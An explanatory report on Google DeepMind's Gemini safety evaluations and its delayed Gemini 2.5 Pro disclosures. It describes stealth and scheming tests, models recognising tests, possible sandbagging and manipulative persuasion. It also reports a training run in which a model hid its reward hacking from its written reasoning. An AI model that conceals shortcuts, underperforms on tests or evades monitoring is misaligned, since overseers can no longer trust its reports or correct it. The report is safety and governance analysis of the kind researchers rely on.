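The standard may also have shifted. After Google changed the method, a newer model received a milder verdict despite scoring higher on some tests, and Google has a commercial interest in that outcome. The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't include the analysis that cleared Deep Think or a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro under the old threshold. With that verdict, readers could have separated the effect of the new model from that of the new method.

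The recalibration had little immediate effect on CBRN safeguards because Google kept them on Gemini 3 Pro. The new standard is also not so lenient that no model could meet it, since a year later Google could not rule out that Argon had. This makes better calibration the more likely explanation, but outsiders still can't check the decision on Deep Think.

### Manipulation and AI research

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people in a study of 610 UK participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

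In simulated conversations, however, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when it wasn't instructed to persuade. Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. The study is only indirect evidence about the CCL, which concerns high-stakes settings where people may behave very differently from someone deciding whether to sign a petition.

To test AI research ability, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that take human engineers several hours. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks but stayed well below the alert threshold overall. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), but it found that AI was starting to automate some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

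### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The safety report followed in October. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber CCLs, so the strength of its safeguards mattered more than for any earlier Gemini model. The report includes evaluations of the safeguards' coverage and resistance to jailbreaks.

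Argon completed all 12 simulated attacks in Google's cyber tests, compared with five for the previous generation. These don't appear to be the same tests on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 out of 13, so the two results aren't good evidence that Gemini went from none to all in a year. The number of attacks fell from 13 to 12, and the previous generation's score is five instead of zero. Google may have changed the attacks, given the older model better tools or compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 12 hard challenges in the older set don't match the new test either, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of those.

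The most useful comparison is therefore 12 against five, if both models faced the same attacks with similar tools. Even that may understate the difference, because Argon got a perfect score and might have completed harder attacks too. Success in a simulation doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

### Stealth and an outside review

Google also tests whether a model has the skills to undermine human control without anyone noticing. Eleven situational awareness challenges require the model to understand and use its own set-up, and four stealth challenges require it to pursue a goal without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro solved three awareness challenges and one stealth challenge, the same numbers as Deep Think before it.

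In 2025, DeepMind researchers used tests of this kind in a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

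Six outside safety specialists each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the argument, with limited input from DeepMind. They described the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

The reviewers doubt the first premise because ordinary mistakes have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, and that a saboteur would have to make a harmful change look innocent, but hiding one change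 may take much less skill than the first premise requires.

On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues find "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" support for the claim that it would lack them in actual use. The tests covered a narrow range of situations, and DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in its release decision. They praise DeepMind for publishing the tests and explaining its reasoning unusually clearly, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field as a whole.

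Argon solved 14 of the 15 stealth and awareness challenges, compared with four for Gemini 3 Pro. Google can therefore no longer use low scores on these tests to argue that its model is incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. It needs evidence that its staff would catch any sabotage, or that the model would not attempt it, and the Argon report addresses these questions in its sections on monitoring and alignment. The test result does not prove that Argon could cause such harm, and it is not evidence that the model is inclined to try.

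### Models that notice they are being tested

All these results could be misleading if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Google ran automated checks for this on Gemini 3 Pro in every domain, and staff also read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests. They found several in which the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one, it reasoned that an instruction was "likely a test" of whether it could change its own settings. In another, it noticed the wrong time on an email, suspected a glitch in the simulation and carried on. Google found no cases of deliberate underperformance.

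That finding depends partly on how openly the model reasons in writing. Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about its output. Google also argued that training gave the model little incentive to write misleading reasoning, because almost none of the rewards depended on the content of the reasoning.

In the Argon report, Google examined what happens when training accidentally penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Signs of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, rose by 26% during the run, while the model's use of words associated with such shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without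 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

Anyone who judged by the written reasoning alone would have thought the model was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. The experiment was small and did not involve deliberate underperformance on safety tests. But if a model learned under similar pressure to stop mentioning that it suspected a test, Google's staff would find fewer signs of the problem in its transcripts, even if it was recognising tests more often.

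## The dispute over the late Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with benchmark scores but no safety document. Over the next five months, critics complained that Google might not have finished testing the model, that it published the results late, and that it published too little for others to check its conclusion. They often treated these as one complaint, but the evidence for each is different.

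### From the March release to the August letter

Google called the March model "experimental", but within days it offered the model to all of Gemini's hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, explained the delay to TechCrunch, saying that Google gives an experimental model a limited release, improves it using feedback, and publishes a model card at the production launch. A model card is a short public document on a model's capabilities and safety tests.

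Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six or seven pages long and listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among Google's tests, but gave no results from them. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". On 28 April, it expanded the card to 17 pages and added the results.

Google released a second preview on 6 May, "a couple of weeks early" according to Kilpatrick's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), and updated the model card on 9 May. It had promised a full technical report once the 2.5 models were out of preview and generally available. That report was out by 26 June, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it, so general availability probably came between 9 May and 26 June.

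On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty British lawmakers had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust".

### What Google had promised

At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The commitment covered models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in scope by Google's own account, since the company had advertised it as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks. The reports were to include the company's safety evaluations, with those for dangerous capabilities disclosed as far as was responsible. In the week of the model's release, Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, quoted the commitment and accused Google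 of breaking it.

Google also promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 (TIME gives the date as February) to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to publicly report the model's capabilities and limitations. It said it would be open about its risk assessments, unless this increased risk or revealed commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It would also explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in those assessments.

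Whether a preview counts as deployment matters only for the Seoul pledges, because the White House text refers to "public releases", and a model that anyone can use for free is clearly a public release. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the lawmakers argue that a model open to anyone on the internet "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". This is the better reading, because a model's flaws can do the public the same harm whatever the company calls the release.

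Google also changed its label for the March model, from "Preview" in April to "Experimental" in May. Under the policy Doshi described, a model that never leaves the experimental stage never needs a card. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, according to a footnote in *Model cards*, the company's dated list of these documents, and the list has no card for it.

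Neither pledge sets a deadline for publishing. Read literally, both allowed Google to release a model in March and report on it in April. The critics' best reply is that a public report is of little use if it can come at any time, so most people would have expected publication at or near release. The delay therefore conflicted more clearly with the purpose of the pledges than with their wording. A short grace period might still be sensible, because a strict launch-day deadline could push safety staff to rush their tests.

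The charge is stronger on outside testing. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google mentioned "third party external testers" in the expanded card but did not name them. It named the UK AI Security Institute and three other testers only in August, when TIME asked. The Seoul pledge sets no deadline for explaining outside testing either, but Google had left a direct question unanswered for months.

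Google rejected the accusation, calling any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August it said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google did not explain, in the statements quoted in these articles, how it interpreted the wording of those commitments.

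### Whether Google tested the model before release

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw the thin April model card as a sign that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He suggested that Google might instead have finished the tests but be holding back the results until the model reached all users.

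Google clearly did some testing before the release, but it is less clear whether this included the dangerous-capability evaluations. In its statement of 2 April, the company mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which in Google's model cards mainly check for things such as content policy violations. In the April card, however, Google wrote that it had carried out a range of evaluations "prior to release", including the Frontier Safety Framework tests.

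The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) no longer included the words "prior to release" and described the Framework tests separately, without dating them. This may have been ordinary editing, since the card now covered two versions of the model. But Google also justified its confidence differently, saying that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had already suggested that the new model would stay below every Critical Capability Level (CCL).

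This reasoning depends on the alert thresholds. If one model stays below them, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the CCLs. By that logic, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its dangerous-capability tests, but the model cards do not show whether it did.

Outsiders could not check this reasoning in March because Google had not published a dangerous-capability report on Gemini 2.0. According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published such a report in June 2024, for a model announced in February 2024.

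Google replied in August that its models go through strict safety checks, including some by outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that it had made no exception for Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March. The institute's work therefore could not have influenced the first release, and its involvement is not evidence of outside testing before the public had access. This was not necessarily a breach, since under the Seoul text companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

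Google gave a similarly ambiguous answer to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on transparency. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company writes that outside safety testers get access "before the model is generally available". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that would be true even if testers first received the model in May, when the public had already been using it for weeks.

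### When the public learned of the cyber alert

Google reported in the 9 May card that the March model had reached the alert threshold for the first cyber uplift CCL, but not the CCL itself. The 28 April version probably already included this finding, since TIME reported that it described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The public therefore most likely learned of the alert 34 days after the model's release, and at the latest 45 days after.

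Reaching the threshold did not make the model too dangerous to release. Google thought a revised version might reach the CCL within a few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The delay mattered mainly because it left outsiders less time to question that plan before the next version arrived. Outsiders who learned of the alert on 28 April had eight days before Google released a model with stronger coding skills.

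Google repeated some of its cyber tests on that second preview and found that the model was still below the CCL. For the other risks, it relied on the March model's results, because that model had not reached the alert thresholds for those risks. This was consistent with Google's method, but the company again published the results after the release, this time three days later.

### What outsiders could check

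Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that the April card came so late and contained so little that nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its safety commitments. The expanded card partly addressed this complaint by describing Google's tests, giving many of the scores and linking to public code for its in-house hacking challenges.

That code was of limited use for checking the cyber alert because the in-house challenges test whether a model can carry out attacks by itself, while the alert concerned how much the model could help a human attacker. To assess that, Google used challenges from an outside company. Readers knew that the model had triggered the alert, and Google published its scores on these challenges, but did not state what score would trigger the alert.

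Google reported less evidence on chemical weapons. It had not run an open-ended chemistry assessment itself. Its outside testers had covered chemistry, but Google reported "solely on internal evaluations", so readers saw only multiple-choice scores. Google also had no dedicated test for the threshold of substantially speeding up AI research, so it wrote "Likely no" in the text, but it put "CCL not reached" in the summary table.

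Stanford CRFM gave Google zero on whether outsiders could reproduce its risk evaluations, after the company replied that it did not publicly disclose the necessary code and prompts. Google also scored zero on whether it evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. The scorers' stated reason for the second zero was that Google had not given precise figures for six kinds of harmful content, rather than the report's delay. They acknowledged that Google had published results for the four risks in its Frontier Safety Framework.

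In their letter, the lawmakers were less accurate about what Google had published. They mentioned only a "minimal" model card that appeared a month after the release, although the 17-page version and the technical report were both public by August. They were right that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations.

### How Google compared with other developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the documents that seven developers had published for their leading models by mid-2025. Four of the developers had published model cards that covered severe risks.

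| Developer and models | Total pages | Pages on severe risks | Pages on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |

The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety evaluations in the technical report for DeepSeek's R1. Google did better on detail than on page count, which is a crude measure. The institute rated the detail in Google's cyber section "high" and in OpenAI's "moderate". Google's clearest weakness was its reporting of outside tests, the subject on which it had also been least forthcoming with journalists.

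In a later comparison, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final safety tests on the model versions they released, but it did not note this for Google. This is consistent with the May card, since Google had repeated only part of its testing on the second preview.

Other companies were late too. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first card. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Bankston called the pattern a "race to the bottom". Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

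### Whether practice changed

Google became more cautious with its next major release, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In May 2025 it held the model back from the public, writing in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations". The model card is dated 1 August, the day Google released Deep Think to subscribers.

Later model cards were mostly on time as well. Google's list gives the date of each card's latest update, so a card dated on launch day was public by then. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash both have launch-day dates. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September 2026, according to Shao (2026) in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*.

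| Model | First access outside Google | First dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, public | 28 April 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, public | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected users | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected users | No card listed by 23 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | No card listed by 23 November |

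Google first gave Argon to people who defend computer networks, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google published a launch post and an updated model card. Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's safety work the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Outsiders still had to wait for the evidence, but most also had to wait for the model, which is a real improvement on 2025, when the public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about a month before seeing any dangerous-capability results.

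Google has published full safety reports less regularly than model cards. In April 2025 it said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned that this could leave specialised versions without published results of their own, even though further training can change a model's behaviour considerably. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. By then the company had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also reached the cyber alert threshold.

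Carbon and Neon are the latest test of whether the improvement will last. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported that Carbon was open only to selected users at first and that Neon followed on 18 November. Neither model had a card in Google's list on 23 November, although Google had added a card for a different model on 5 November, after announcing Carbon. Google may have published safety results for Carbon and Neon elsewhere. If it did not, Carbon's first users had gone 26 days without a card, twice as long as Argon's first users did. Argon's report can't substitute for one on Carbon, because Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, and Google describes Carbon as stronger.
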